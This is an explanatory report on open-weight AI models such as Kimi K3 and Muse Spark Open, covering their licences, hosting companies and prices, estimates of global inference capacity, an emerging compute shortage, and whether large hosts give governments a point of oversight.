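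These licences reflect a problem for developers that give their models away. Training is expensive, and under a permissive licence other companies can sell the result and keep all the money. But outside hosts also help developers that have few chips. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that releasing the weights could spread Kimi K3 far beyond Moonshot's own limited computing capacity. The revenue share lets Moonshot earn money from chips it doesn't own.

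### Who serves open-weight models, and at what price

Several kinds of company offer the large open-weight models. Except for the developers, the examples below come from Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open*, which lists places to get the model.

| Kind of company | Examples | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Moonshot AI, DeepSeek | Access to its own models |
| Hyperscaler | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Models from many developers, beside its other cloud services |
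| Specialist host | Baseten, Fireworks AI, Modal, Together AI | Fast serving of other companies' models |
| Neocloud | Nebius | Rented chips, and access to models that run on them |
| Chip designer | Groq | Access to models that run on its own chips |
| Router | OpenRouter | One account that passes requests to many hosts |

A single request can involve several of these companies. For example, Microsoft's customers buy Kimi K3 through their Azure accounts, and Fireworks provides the model service (TechNode, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026).

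Moonshot lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at two thirds the price of Kimi K3. The last column below shows the price of a chat message with 2,000 new input tokens and 500 output tokens.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Chat message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | $5 | $25 | 2.3 cents |
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 | 1.4 cents |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 | 0.9 cents |

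Token prices can mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) compares cost per task, and gives $0.84 for Meta's Muse Spark Open and about $2 for each of the other two. Muse Spark Open also scored lower on Artificial Analysis's index, at 39, compared with 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3. A customer whose tasks are easy enough for all three would save more than half by choosing Muse Spark Open.

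### How much the world's chips can serve

Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated how many tokens all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) could produce together. Their method, in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, works out for each step how long a 72-chip rack would need to do the arithmetic and how long it would need to move the data, and takes the longer of the two:

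time for a step = max(arithmetic time, data-transfer time)

This is reasonable because the chips can load the weights for one layer while still calculating the previous one. According to a summary in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the world's Blackwell chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on requests of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. That would be about 2.5 tokens a second for each person on Earth, or roughly 160,000 words a day.

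Memory bandwidth usually limits how many agents can run, so it can be used to estimate roughly how many the world could run. Epoch AI multiplies the number of AI chips sold by each chip's bandwidth and gets 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, about the bandwidth of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. About 9 million GB300 chips would have the same bandwidth. They could run some 6 million Kimi K3 agents around the clock at August's speeds, or twice as many with September's software.

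Six million agents would write about 200 million tokens a second, a hundredth of the 20 billion. The rate is this low because each agent request rereads a long conversation to produce a few hundred tokens, Kimi K3 uses about three times as many active parameters as K2.6, and real software falls well short of the theoretical limit. The estimate of 6 million agents is itself too high, because it counts chips that companies use for training or advertising, and older chips run a model of this size very badly.

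Epoch AI found that shipped bandwidth had been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Two more years at that rate would raise the estimate to about 100 million agents by the end of 2027, but growth will probably slow. Epoch AI's newer measure, the Inference Performance Index, estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. Epoch AI reported that the capacity of all AI chips sold, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold.

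*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to Blackwell chips, which provide about 73% of the capacity for agents but only 50% of the peak arithmetic speed. A GB300 can serve eight times as many agent requests as an H200. Rubin, the next generation, improves on the GB300 by only about 2.2 times, which is one reason Epoch AI expects slower growth. The index also ignores software quality, and the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput in a test with Kimi K3.

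### Demand is growing faster

Emberson and Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows three to four times a year, while demand grows about ten times. Epoch AI presents this as the researchers' own view. At those rates, demand that started at a tenth of supply would overtake it in a little over two years. In spring 2026, they concluded that a shortage was close or had already begun.

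The tenfold growth probably overstates the extra work for the chips. On OpenRouter, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August and people used 1.4 trillion, but more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from the cache, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Moonshot charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens. At that discount, 100 input tokens, 85 of them cached, cost about as much as 24 uncached ones. Cached conversations still take up memory, and the memory maker Micron expects the memory chip shortage to worsen in 2027 and 2028.

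Spending on computing is another measure of demand. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's roughly quadruples each year and OpenAI's roughly triples, close to the growth in supply. The two companies may need less computing than the token counts imply, or they may be buying all they can get.

Supply can't respond quickly to higher prices. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* breaks the threefold yearly growth in the world's computing power into factors, including 1.4 from better chips and 1.2 from new factories. These two multiply to only 1.7, so the rest has to come from other sources. A shortage of the machines that print the most advanced chips will limit new factories until at least 2030.

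### What scarcity does to small hosts

The shortage was already visible in spring 2026. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, reported that the hourly rent for a Blackwell chip had risen 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. Large companies also ran short. Anthropic changed its terms to discourage heavy use at busy hours, and OpenAI's finance chief said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked computing power, according to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*.

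A longer contract can hurt a small host more than the higher price. At $4.08 per chip per hour, eight Blackwell chips cost about $286,000 for one year and $858,000 for three, and a 72-chip rack costs about $2.6 million for one year and $7.7 million for three. A start-up that signs for three years has to find customers for all that time, while competitors move to newer chips that produce tokens more cheaply. Large hosts can spread this risk over many customers, and hyperscalers that bought their chips before the shortage don't pay the higher rent.

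Competition from Moonshot, the developer, adds to the pressure on other hosts. Kimi K3.1 Pro has as many parameters as Kimi K3, so it should cost about as much to serve, but Moonshot charges a third less for it. If the discount also applies to cached input, a server that costs $38 an hour has to handle about 880 agent requests an hour to match Moonshot's API price, up from 590 for K3.

Small hosts can compete by offering smaller models that run well on cheaper chips, specialising in customers who can't send data to a large cloud, or getting extra requests through a router to fill quiet hours. A chip shortage can help a host that has a long contract at the old price, but a company entering the market during the shortage pays more for its chips than the hosts it competes with.

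### Large hosts as a point of oversight

A few companies do most of the hosting, so governments could use them to control how people use powerful models. Five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power. Hosts can check who their customers are, notice unusual use, and close accounts, and governments can require them to do so. This works best for closed models, since the developer and its cloud partners hold all the authorised copies.

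Kimi K3's licence extends some of this control to an open-weight model. Graham and Xu argue that Moonshot's wish for revenue also makes the model easier to regulate. Nearly every large host needs a contract with Moonshot, so a US government that wanted to block the model could bar American companies from signing one, without stopping people from downloading the file. To block DeepSeek's models, which need no contract, the government would have to regulate the hosts themselves.

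Neither approach covers someone who runs the model privately, and no government can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Kimi K3 fits on one eight-chip server that rents for about $38 an hour, and its licence allows internal use without contacting Moonshot. Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that the company also published a 47-page technical report with details of the serving software, which makes private hosting easier. Muse Spark Open runs on two linked Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB of memory each. Letem světem Applem's *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that four of these desktops produced more than 36 tokens a second in Apple's tests.

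Developers can build some protection into the weights. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because anyone can run it without outside safeguards. But both licences allow users to retrain the models, so a skilled user may be able to undo some of this protection.

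A private copy is still limited by the number of chips that run it. The next table uses August's speeds for Kimi K3 at 50 tokens a second per agent, SemiAnalysis' costs for a very large owner, and 2.5 kilowatts per chip.

| Agents working at once | Hardware | Cost per year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One eight-chip B300 server | $160,000 | 20 kilowatts |
| 50 | One GB300 rack | $1.5 million | 180 kilowatts |
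| 10,000 | 200 racks | $290 million | 36 megawatts |
| 1 million | 20,000 racks | $29 billion | 3.6 gigawatts |

Someone with one server could use a few agents to look for weaknesses in a company's network, and oversight of large hosts would do little to stop them. Replacing the staff of a large company, or holding persuasive conversations with millions of people every day, takes hundreds or thousands of racks. An operator would have to buy or rent those racks from a few suppliers and find a site with enough electricity, and a government can notice both.

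Such oversight also depends on where the chips are. An American rule wouldn't bind a Chinese cloud company, but Chinese hosts have much less hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. This limit weakens every month as better software lets the same racks run more agents.
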